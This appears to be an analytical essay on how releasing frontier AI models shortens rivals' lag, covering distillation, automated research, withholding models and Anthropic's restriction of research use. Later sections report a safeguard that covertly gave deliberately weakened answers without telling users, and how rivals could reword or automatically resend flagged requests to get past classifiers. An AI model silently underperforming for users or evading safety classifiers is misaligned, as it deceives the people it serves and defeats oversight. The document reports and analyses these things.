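Chinese companies also invent methods. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. It published both, so the leaders can use them. Epoch AI doubts that inventing methods or copying them gives the followers enough of an advantage to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Copying also takes time. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of a release, it might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would be working on something else by then.

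A leader that holds back its best models makes the follower look closer than it is. scaling01 suspects this explains much of K3's apparent success, because Anthropic and OpenAI probably had stronger models they hadn't released. In that case, the measured gap would narrow because the leaders released less.

### Looking for the effect of release

One test is whether a follower's progress speeds up when a useful teacher model becomes available. scaling01 ran a rough version by comparing how quickly companies' scores rose on the Artificial Analysis index. Starting sometime between August and October 2025, the leading Chinese companies improved faster than the American ones, despite having less compute and weaker models to help them. The change could mark the start of large-scale distillation.

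But scaling01 doesn't consider it a particularly good estimate. Catching up may just be easier than leading, and companies can easily train for the skills that the index measures. The analysis also focused on the two Chinese companies that had improved most. The biggest problem is that the catch-up appears on the Artificial Analysis index but not on the ECI. If distillation had improved the companies' models generally, the catch-up should appear on both.

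A better version would follow a single company, such as MiniMax, whose rapid switch to a new Claude model gives a precise starting date. If MiniMax was training similar models before and after that date, it could check whether the later ones suddenly improved in the areas it had been asking Claude about.

Moonshot's alleged requests to Claude were largely about coding, data analysis and computer use. K3 is near the frontier in coding, and scaling01 reports that it equals Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. But on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. We would expect this pattern from distillation, but also from a company that focuses on coding because customers pay for it. Such a company would ask Claude about coding and also spend most of its own reinforcement learning on it.

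Traces of the teacher's style are less useful evidence, since a student model can pick them up from text on the web. Even if a student had certainly trained on Claude's answers, it might have learned nothing more valuable than phrases Claude often uses.

A more promising test uses skills that the leaders don't sell. OpenAI and Anthropic block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a follower can't easily buy good examples of that work. If distillation matters a lot, followers should be weaker at cyberattacks than at ordinary programming. Some results fit this. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. scaling01 notes that GLM-5.2 only equals Opus 4.5 on AISI's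 longer cyber exercises, although Z.AI's coding results put it close to Opus 4.8.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 point the other way. The model's cyber skills resembled those of a closed model from February 2026, while its overall abilities resembled those of one from December 2025, so it was closer to the frontier in the skill that the leaders restrict. It also scored 42% to Opus 4.8's 61% on PortBench, which tests translating programs between languages, something no company stops customers from doing. Unfamiliar tests may therefore explain GLM-5.2's weaknesses just as well as missing training data does. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) uses the cyber skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.AI model, to argue that distilled models are no longer consistently inferior.

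The leaders' own progress also complicates the test. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Followers would have trailed after such a jump even if they had never distilled anything.

Comparing companies that distil with companies that don't might help, if we could tell them apart. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories such as Moonshot are desperate for good data, whereas laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. It noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of the large companies, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the biggest campaign. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, isn't among the six accused companies, but it may have distilled without being detected. It also has so much data of its own that comparing it with Moonshot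 would be a poor way to measure the effect of distillation.

Cutting off access would be the most direct test of how much release shortens the lead, and the withholding of Mythos Preview and the suspension of Fable 5 might provide one. However, several things tend to change at once. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Chinese companies were then facing both tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, so a wider gap wouldn't show which had caused it.

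### How large could the effect be?

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) takes the strongest view and finds that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Its report has a classified annex, so the committee may have evidence that outsiders can't examine.

At the other extreme, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that companies mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the real leaps in capability. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. He suspects that Chinese companies distil because hiring experts to write the same data is slower and much more expensive. They have plenty of experts, so without distillation they would spend more money and take somewhat longer, but would probably reach the same capability.

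Epoch AI's estimate falls in between. It guesses that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's training also used other methods, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on the effect of distillation.

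We can roughly estimate this in months. Suppose that effective compute at the frontier (compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it) grows tenfold a year, and that a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. If both used it equally well, the follower would be twelve months behind. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, so something has saved them about five months. That would require using their compute about 2.6 times as efficiently as the leader. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, a follower with equal efficiency would be 17 months behind, so the saving would be about ten months.

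Those months come from copied ideas, new staff and the followers' own inventions as well as from distillation. Under the first set of assumptions, a threefold saving from distillation alone would be worth almost six months, more than the followers have saved in total. Either distillation saves less than that, or the followers are less efficient than the leaders in other ways and distillation partly offsets this.

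Followers could also shorten the lead by using released models as research labour. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 1.5 makes research about 25% faster. If a follower needs seven months to catch up using these models, it would need almost nine without them. The actual saving is probably smaller, because larger training runs also drive progress and a follower that lost access to Claude could use its own model.

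Release could have shortened the lead by anything from a few weeks to about half a year, on the current evidence. For general capability, the lower half of that range seems more likely, since the gap on the ECI didn't shrink during the largest alleged campaigns. The effect may be greater in coding and agent work, at least for a while. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that Claude Opus 4.6 was an unusually valuable teacher of agentic skills because no other model quite matched it, but that this advantage would fade within months.

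## What happens to the lead and to timelines when research is automated?

The evidence on how releases have affected the lead comes from a period when people did most of the research. As AI systems take over more of the research, a company's pace will depend more on the quality of the models it can use. That could help the leader, which has the best model first, or the follower, which can rent a model it didn't have to develop.

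### The case that the leader pulls away

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that automated research could favor the leader. Amodei thought that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, and that if China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. He raised the possibility that, because AI systems can eventually help make even smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

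When a company finishes a better model, its researchers use it to work faster and finish the next one sooner. A rival with a worse model goes through this cycle more slowly. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that this feedback loop was already speeding up Anthropic's work substantially. He thought the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself might be only one to two years away.

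In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball expects each frontier laboratory's effective workforce to grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. Most of these workers would be AI systems, which need chips to run, so the size of a company's workforce would depend largely on how many chips it could spare. This is why Amodei's argument rests on China not having enough chips.

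Amodei also explained that DeepSeek had come so close because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million produced huge gains, so several companies with strong base models could afford to copy OpenAI's o1. He expected this to end quickly as everyone spent more. The American lead on the ECI widened during 2025, which partly supports him, but Kimi K3 later narrowed it again.

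### The fast follower

Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, doubts that automated research protects the leader. In his hypothetical example, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. If OpenAI then releases GPT-8, a follower can use it to train GPT-9 and take the lead, while spending far less because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

This requires the follower to have about as much compute as the leader. The follower could rent GPT-8's labour, which runs on OpenAI's chips, but it would need chips of its own for experiments and for training GPT-9. Copied methods may also be worth less to a company with few chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that Whitfill co-wrote, cite an estimate that better algorithms made pretraining about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at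 frontier scale. They illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. So Whitfill's argument fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which could each follow the other, much better than it fits MiniMax or Z.AI. Amodei was writing about followers that lack chips, so the two men could both be right.

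The leader also has to release the model promptly. If OpenAI used GPT-8 internally for three months before selling it, it would start work on GPT-9 three months before the follower. With equal chips and skill, the follower would finish three months later. The follower would have saved the cost of developing GPT-7 and GPT-8, but would take the lead only if it used the savings to buy more chips or spent less time testing.

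Whitfill's argument also depends on customers being able to use GPT-8 for frontier AI research. He asks whether OpenAI could stop them, legally or technically. Anthropic already tries to prevent this use of Fable 5 by passing such requests to an older model.

A customer who can give GPT-8 research tasks doesn't get its weights, its training data or the records of the experiments that failed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and about 90% went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Whitfill suggests that a follower would save most of the cost if it could skip this work. But Cunningham and colleagues' paper also cites similar ratios for Chinese companies, so those followers apparently still do a great deal of experimenting themselves.

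This may change as models improve, because a model that could do all of a laboratory's research could also rediscover most of what its staff know. The follower would need little besides that model and enough chips. Whitfill's argument is therefore weak as a description of 2026, but it gets stronger as research comes closer to being fully automated.

### A simple model of the gap

We can put research labour and distillation into one equation. Let G be the gap between leader and follower, in months of unaided work. The leader does a months' worth of unaided work in each calendar month, and the follower does b months' worth. The follower also closes a share k of the remaining gap each month by distillation. Then

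dG/dt = a − b − kG

The gap grows because the leader works faster, and shrinks because the follower learns from the leader's outputs. A bigger gap gives the follower more to learn, so the two effects eventually balance, at

G = (a − b) / k

By then the follower is also advancing at pace a, partly through its own work and partly through distillation, so it needs G/a calendar months to reach the leader's present position.

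The numbers below are invented, although a pace of 1.5 for the leader is consistent with Anthropic's August risk report.

| Case | a | b | k | Gap in months of unaided work | Lag in calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Less help with research | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Half as much distillation | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.025 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.025 | 12 | 8.0 |

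Slowing the follower's own research from 1.4 to 1.2 triples the lag, because the lag is proportional to the difference between the leader's pace and the follower's, which grows from 0.1 to 0.3. Halving distillation doubles the lag. Doing both multiplies it by six, so each measure adds more months to the lag if the leader also takes the other.

The lag takes a long time to reach these values. It moves halfway to its new value in about 14 months when k is 0.05, and in about 28 months when k is 0.025. If the leader moved from the first case to the last overnight, the follower would be only about 3.1 months behind after a year and 4.3 months behind after two. In this model, a restriction of a few months hardly changes the lag.

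Nobody has measured k, and we can't work it out from the lag alone. A follower with b = 1.2 and k = 0.05 and one with b = 1.0 and k = 0.083 both end up four months behind, though the first does more of its own research and the second relies more on distillation. Most measurements put Chinese or open-weight models four to eight months behind in 2026, which fits many combinations of b and k.

In this model, distillation cannot put a follower ahead, because it stops helping when the gap reaches zero. The follower can overtake the leader only if b is greater than a. That could happen if the follower had more chips or better ideas, or if the leader spent much of its time on safety tests that the follower skipped.

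The equation leaves out that releases come in jumps, that a leader can learn from what its followers publish, and that a follower's base model may be too weak to learn from the leader's outputs. Its most serious flaw is that it holds a and b constant. If each better model speeds up work on the next, both should rise.

### When the pace keeps rising

Imagine two companies with equal compute whose pace depends only on the AI model they use. This is close to Whitfill's scenario, in which research is fully automated. Suppose the leader's pace doubles every twelve months, and the follower is eight months behind and uses only its own models, without distilling the leader's.

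The follower works at 63% of the leader's pace. The leader worked at that same pace eight months ago, so the follower goes through the same stages eight months later and remains exactly eight months behind. But the amount of progress in those eight months grows, doubling after a year, so the leader's advantage in capability grows too.

Cunningham and colleagues may be making a similar point when they warn that small differences in technical skill between developers could lead to large gaps in effective capability and power. A lead of a few months matters more when that is enough time to change what AI systems can do.

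Next, suppose the leader starts to release each model two months after finishing it. The follower can now work with a model that is two months old instead of eight. Its pace rises by about 41%, from 63% to 89% of the leader's. It is 4.7 months behind after one year and 3.3 months behind after two. The lag approaches two months but doesn't fall below that, because the follower's own model is then as good as anything the leader sells.

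In this example, if the leader releases its models promptly, the follower almost catches up but does not overtake it. With distillation, the lag could fall below two months. If the leader has more chips, its lead can also grow when measured in time, which is closer to what Amodei described.

### How strong is the feedback?

These examples assume that better models speed up research a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the effect is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if developers get no more researchers or chips. In their model, this happens if

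R × E × C > 1

where R is the return to research effort, E is how much a more capable model increases research effort, and C is how much better algorithms increase capability.

The estimate of R is based on two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so developers need about a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so R is about 1. The estimate of C is based on how ECI scores rise with training compute, and assumes that better algorithms help in the same way. Under that assumption, a 15% improvement in efficiency is worth about one ECI point.

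E therefore has to be at least 15% per point. If a model that scores one point higher makes research 15% more productive, the extra research will raise the next model's score by another point, and so on. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

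Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase in productivity has been at most about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with Claude, and 9% per point compounds to about a factor of four over 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

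This calculation is rough, even for this field. The staff's estimate of the productivity gain was for Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The staff also probably overestimated the gain. If the true uplift was between 1.5 and 2.5 times, productivity rose by only about 3% to 6% per point.

However, an average since early 2025 may hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share may have started out tiny, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have moved so many chips away from other research if the models weren't useful.

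In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe their calibration as a very loose first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, such as a shortage of data or chips, but find none of the evidence overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one. An acceleration may also be hard to foresee. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model to show that AI progress can start to amplify itself before it visibly speeds up, and that it can be rapid without amplifying itself.

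An acceleration could come in spurts. Training a model involves many processes, and AI may be able to improve only some of them. For instance, if the code that runs on the chips reaches 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. The leader would then pull ahead while the easy improvements lasted and slow down when they ran out. Followers with access to the same models could find those improvements too, which would narrow the gap again.

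### Keeping the best model inside the company

A leader can respond to the fast-follower problem by selling a weaker model than the one it uses internally. The leader keeps up its own pace, while followers get less help and worse training data.

In February 2026 Anthropic wasn't visibly doing this. It described Claude Opus 4.6 as "our best model" in its risk report, and any customer could buy access to it. In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained. The public could also use a version of that model, Fable 5, with restrictions on AI research.

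Anthropic was using a better model, Model 2, internally within about five weeks of releasing Fable 5. That estimate is based on the company's August report, which covered events up to 15 July, according to thezvi. Anthropic called Model 2 a noticeable improvement for internal work, but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic may not be withholding Model 2 to protect its lead. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Thezvi suggests the model may be too specialised for general customers or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may worry about accelerating others. The effect on followers is the same whatever the reason.

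In the gap model, even a slightly better internal model can substantially lengthen the follower's lag if the advantage is permanent. If it raises the leader's pace from 1.5 to 1.6, while the follower stays at 1.4 and distils as before, the lag eventually rises from 1.3 months to 2.5. After three months, however, it has risen only to about 1.4. To gain much from this policy, the leader has to keep an advantage of this size for years, replacing each internal model with a better one before followers catch up.

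The delay between internal use and release is easier to observe. Anthropic was already testing Mythos on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave selected partners access, but most customers had to wait for the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. The public therefore waited at least 75 days. In that time, a leader working at 1.5 times its unaided pace would do work that would take about 3.7 months unaided.

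There is only indirect evidence of how long OpenAI staff had GPT-6 Astra before its release. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from roughly $150 in early July 2026 to about $600 in late August. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, guesses that the rise began when staff got access to the model that became Astra. OpenAI had started to release Astra by the time he wrote this on 6 September, so if he is right, staff had it for at most about six weeks before release.

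These dates overstate the leader's advantage a little. Anthropic says a new model usually takes several days or weeks to become the default among its staff. The staff also mostly had good models already, so the advantage is only the new model's improvement over the old one.

Some of an internal model's capability will reach followers anyway. If Anthropic trains a commercial model on data that Model 2 generated, a follower can distil the commercial model and gain some of the capability that came from Model 2. Someone could also steal the weights. Anthropic's February report says that its security measures aren't designed to stop state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, or insiders with persistent access to the systems that hold its models. Yet the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that companies with models capable of automating AI research protect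 them against even the best-resourced attackers. Such attackers have more reason to steal a leader's best models if the leader keeps those models to itself.

### Does release bring the frontier forward?

In the gap model, nothing the follower does affects the leader's pace, so releasing a model affects how soon followers reach a capability but not how soon the leader does. If the leader reaches it in January 2028, the follower reaches it in February with a lag of 1.3 months, or in September with a lag of eight months.

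Release could also change the leader's own timeline, most directly through revenue. Customers pay for released models, and the leader spends the money on more chips, which help it build better models. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model and find that, if it is strong enough, it can contribute to self-sustaining acceleration or even produce it without any improvement in algorithms. They conclude that if progress still depends on compute, even small obstacles to deploying models will slow revenue and therefore later training runs.

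The effect of a single release may be modest, because AI companies have funded most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. Investors might keep funding a company that holds back its best model if they believe it will sell that model or something better later, but they would be less patient if it held back everything.

Serving customers also uses chips that could run experiments, so withholding a model may speed up research at first. Suppose a company uses half its chips for customers. If it stopped serving them, it could double its research compute, which would make research about 37% faster by Greenblatt's formula. But it would have less money for new chips. If its stock of chips doubled each year instead of growing 3.3-fold, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI chips worldwide, its advantage in research compute would disappear after about 17 months. After that,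 it would have less research compute than if it had released the model. The half share and the yearly doubling are invented, and a company that withheld only its best model would lose much less revenue. Still, the example shows why withholding a model can speed up a breakthrough expected within a year and delay one expected in five.

Competition could also change how carefully the leader works. A developer with an eight-month lead can spend three months on extra safety tests and still be ahead, but one with a 1.3-month lead can't. Anthropic's own policy now depends more on what its competitors do. The company used to promise to reduce the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Its current policy separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers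 with the weakest protections would set the pace." It says this situation hasn't arisen yet, and it commits to stricter measures if it can be confident that its competitors will take them too.

That is good evidence that competitors affect a leader's plans, but it doesn't show how much sooner new models arrive. Withholding a model may not relieve the competitive pressure, because rivals can respond to the announcement alone. When Anthropic disclosed Model 2, OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because of its cyber capabilities. An analyst quoted by Axios thought Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first if it was the only leading company that didn't slow down. OpenAI's managers could easily draw the same conclusion.

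Release also increases the number of AI-assisted researchers across the field. Suppose five companies each do one unit of research. If AI multiplies only the leader's output by 1.5, together they do 5.5 units. If it does the same for all five, they do 7.5, or 36% more. The frontier moves faster only if the leader learns from the others' extra work, as it sometimes will. For example, Amodei expected American companies to adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency improvements they hadn't already discovered.

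But much of the extra work would probably repeat what the leader had already done, particularly if everyone used the same model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a common view that AI agents contribute to frontier research but so far find only the easy improvements. Five companies that use the same agent to look for easy improvements will mostly find the same ones. This helps the followers catch up but does little for the leader.

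Copying could even slow progress at the frontier. If a follower can cheaply reproduce an advance within months, the leader earns less from it and has less reason to pay for the next one. There is little sign of this so far. Amodei says that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings, and often more, on building smarter models. A short lead may also encourage investment, since a company can charge the highest prices only while it has the best model.

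Overall, general release probably speeds up progress at the frontier, mainly because revenue pays for chips, though this benefit takes a year or more to build up. It is likely to speed up followers more, who get better tools and training data as soon as the model is on sale.

Existing forecasts don't help much in estimating the size of the effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR survey on whether growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. Experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave 8%. The paper also cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. As the paper reports them, neither forecast distinguishes between companies selling their best models and keeping them to themselves. The paper's own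 models cover either a single company or the whole economy, and they include no rival that can learn from the leader's releases.

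## Can restrictions on AI research use blunt the effect?

A developer can sell a model to the public and still try to stop rivals from using it for frontier AI research. It can forbid that use in its contracts, refuse to serve particular companies, or screen each request and withhold help with those that look like frontier research. Anthropic has tried all of these, so most of the evidence is about Claude.

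### Contract terms

Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using Claude "to develop any products or services that compete with our Services." They list as an example training any AI or machine-learning model, so read literally, they might cover a student who trains a spam filter with Claude's help. The commercial terms, which apply to companies that use the API, focus on competing products and competing AI models.

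In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers from using its models' output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Google's terms for the Gemini API contained a similar ban. Anthropic calls such restrictions standard across the industry, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The bans cover research labour as well as distillation, because a rival that has Claude write a training script for its next model is using Claude to develop a competitor.

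These terms restrict how customers use the model, so a rival developer could still legitimately use Claude to answer support requests or maintain its payroll software. Anthropic sees only the requests sent to the model, so it can't easily tell whether data-loading code will end up in a frontier training run. A court might be able to find out, but lawsuits take years, and a foreign company that bought access through a reseller is hard to sue.

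Contract terms alone mainly slow the rivals that respect them. Anthropic gives this as a reason in its Fable 5 system card for enforcing the ban technically, which it says "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms."

### Refusing to serve rivals

A developer that bans a company altogether doesn't have to work out what each request is for. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. It has also cut off American rivals' access to its models.

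At the end of July 2025, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude through the API. Kylie Robison reported in Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with OpenAI's own models at coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also broken its terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that everyone in the industry tests competitors' models, and Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a week later, so the cut-off came too late to affect that model much.

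In June 2025, Anthropic also cut most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding-tool company, amid reports that its rival OpenAI would acquire Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf* (2025). OpenAI's deal fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Windsurf regained its access to Claude.

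In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude had stopped working in Cursor. In a message to them reported by the newsletter Core Memory, xAI co-founder Tony Wu wrote that, according to Cursor, Anthropic had a new policy on its major competitors. He expected xAI's productivity to suffer, but thought the loss would also push the company to develop its own coding products and models.

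Wu's message is unusually direct evidence that a rival's researchers valued a released model. But it was a manager's prediction, made in the first few days, and nobody has published a measurement of how much xAI or OpenAI slowed down. His remark about developing alternatives suggests that any slowdown may be temporary. A company that has built its own good coding model no longer needs Claude and can sell that model to other followers.

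Cursor stands between Anthropic and the tool's users, so refusal also works only if somebody can tell which company they work for. That is fairly easy when an American company's engineers sign in with their work accounts. It is much harder with the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of using tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, because their engineers could use the same kind of account for research.

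### The safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included a safeguard against "frontier LLM development", or work on the most capable large language models. The system card's original description, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), gave examples such as pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for spreading a training run over many chips, and machine learning chip design. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

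When Fable 5's classifiers for cybersecurity or biology flagged a request, Fable 5 handed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user, an arrangement that Anthropic calls a fallback. The research safeguard worked differently. Fable 5 would answer the request itself, less well than it could, and the user would get no notice. Anthropic named three methods for weakening the answers:

- It could modify the prompt, for instance by adding instructions before the model reads the request.
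- It could use steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction.
- It could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

Anthropic expected Claude to "still respond helpfully" and to lose only its effectiveness at developing frontier models, according to another passage from the card, which Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Limiting the effect this narrowly was hard, and Anthropic says that early prototypes of the safeguard made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning.

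Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, explains that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic reversed the decision the next day, apologised, and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did for cybersecurity and biology.

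### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic said it chose an invisible safeguard because it could target it more narrowly than a visible one. In the statement that Willison reproduces, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said the invisible safeguard let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake).

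Suppose a rival's engineers ask for help with a pretraining pipeline and get a notice that the request has fallen back. They can reword it until the notice stops appearing, and automate the rewording. They will soon get past a classifier that recognises only the most obvious requests, so Anthropic has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones.

Without a notice, the engineers can't easily tell a deliberately weak answer from an ordinary bad one. They could still test for the safeguard by giving Fable 5 tasks with known solutions, but they would need about 80 tasks with each of two wordings to reliably detect a drop in its success rate from 80% to 60%. If the safeguard were visible, they could learn from a single request whether a wording gets past it.

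An invisible safeguard may also slow a rival more each time it works. An engineer who sees a fallback knows to try another company's model, but one who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately weak may spend days building on it. The same thing happens to harmless researchers whose requests the classifier flags by mistake, which helps explain the anger.

Anthropic accepted more of these mistakes by making the safeguard visible. Goldman reports that the company warned Fortune that users might see more false positives. The revised system card says that Anthropic prioritized the classifiers' robustness and coverage to launch Fable 5 sooner, and would improve their precision later.

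When a request is flagged in Anthropic's apps, Opus now answers it and the user sees a notice. API customers get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up an automatic fallback. A rival that runs thousands of agents could easily write code to resend refused requests to another model.

Anthropic's system card justifies restricting this work by citing the concern in the February *Risk Report* about accelerating developers with weaker safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a spokesperson also told Fortune that the United States and its allies have an advantage in chips and in the software that runs them efficiently. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to erode this advantage, for example by optimising chips that foreign adversaries develop. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that the motive may be partly commercial, but considers that legitimate too.

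What the safeguard has to cover depends on the reason for it. Anthropic might need to restrict using its models for only a few kinds of specialised programming if the aim is to protect the American advantage in chips, but it would have to restrict using them for much of the everyday work of an AI laboratory to avoid speeding up other developers in general.

### What later models restrict

Anthropic has kept the research safeguard but changed its description. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a support page that also covers Fable 5.1, lists distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and "kernel development for certain non-standard chips." A kernel is a small program that performs one kind of calculation on a chip. Badly written kernels can waste much of a chip's computing power, so good ones are especially valuable to a company whose chips don't yet have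 mature software. The addition of kernel development fits the national-security reason. The page no longer mentions pretraining pipelines, but it gives only examples, so the classifiers may still cover them.

The system card for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September, gives the safeguard less prominence. Its summary and introduction mention restrictions in biology and cybersecurity but not in AI research. According to dsebastien's notes on the Claude models, Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 on 9 November, and Fable models have extra safeguards in fields including AI research.

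Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says Opus 5 has no classifier for frontier model development, while Opus 5.5 has one similar to Fable's. When that classifier flags a request, Opus 5 answers it instead. Opus 5.5 was evaluated with these safeguards on, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* says this probably lowered some of its benchmark scores.

It is less clear whether OpenAI and Google screen for the same use. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged in June that Fable 5's safety filters, taken together, were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after the reversal. If another company sells a comparable model without a research classifier, a rival can send its flagged requests there.

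### How much does a fallback slow a rival?

The effect depends on how much of the rival's work the safeguard covers and how good the next best model is. Take the earlier example of a model that does 60% of a rival's research five times faster, for an overall speed-up of 1.92. Suppose that the safeguard affects a sixth of this AI-assisted work, and the fallback does that part three times faster than people would. The overall speed-up is then

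1 / (0.4 + 0.5/5 + 0.1/3) ≈ 1.88

The table repeats the calculation for other cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Share of AI-assisted work affected | Fallback 4.5 times faster than people | Fallback 3 times faster | No AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 1.91 | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| Half | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.32 |
| All | 1.88 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

If a rival has a good fallback model, the restriction barely slows it, however much of its work is restricted. Leaving the rival with no AI help on a sixth of its work would slow it as much as moving all of its work to the fallback that triples its unaided speed. But a single developer can't leave its rivals without AI help while they have other models.

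We can estimate the effect on the lead by putting these speed-ups into Greenblatt's formula and the earlier gap model. We assume that the leader works at 1.5 times its unaided pace and that the follower closes 5% of the gap each month by distillation. With no restriction, the follower ends up about 0.9 months behind. If a sixth of its AI-assisted work goes to the fallback, which makes work three times faster, it ends up 1.2 months behind. If all of that work goes to the fallback, the lag is 2.3 months. As before, the lag would approach these values slowly.

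At its launch, Fable 5 was clearly better at difficult programming than its fallback, Opus 4.8. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a set of tasks from real software projects, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. The difference was smaller on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, even though a safeguard of some kind switched the work to Opus 4.8 in about a fifth of the attempts.

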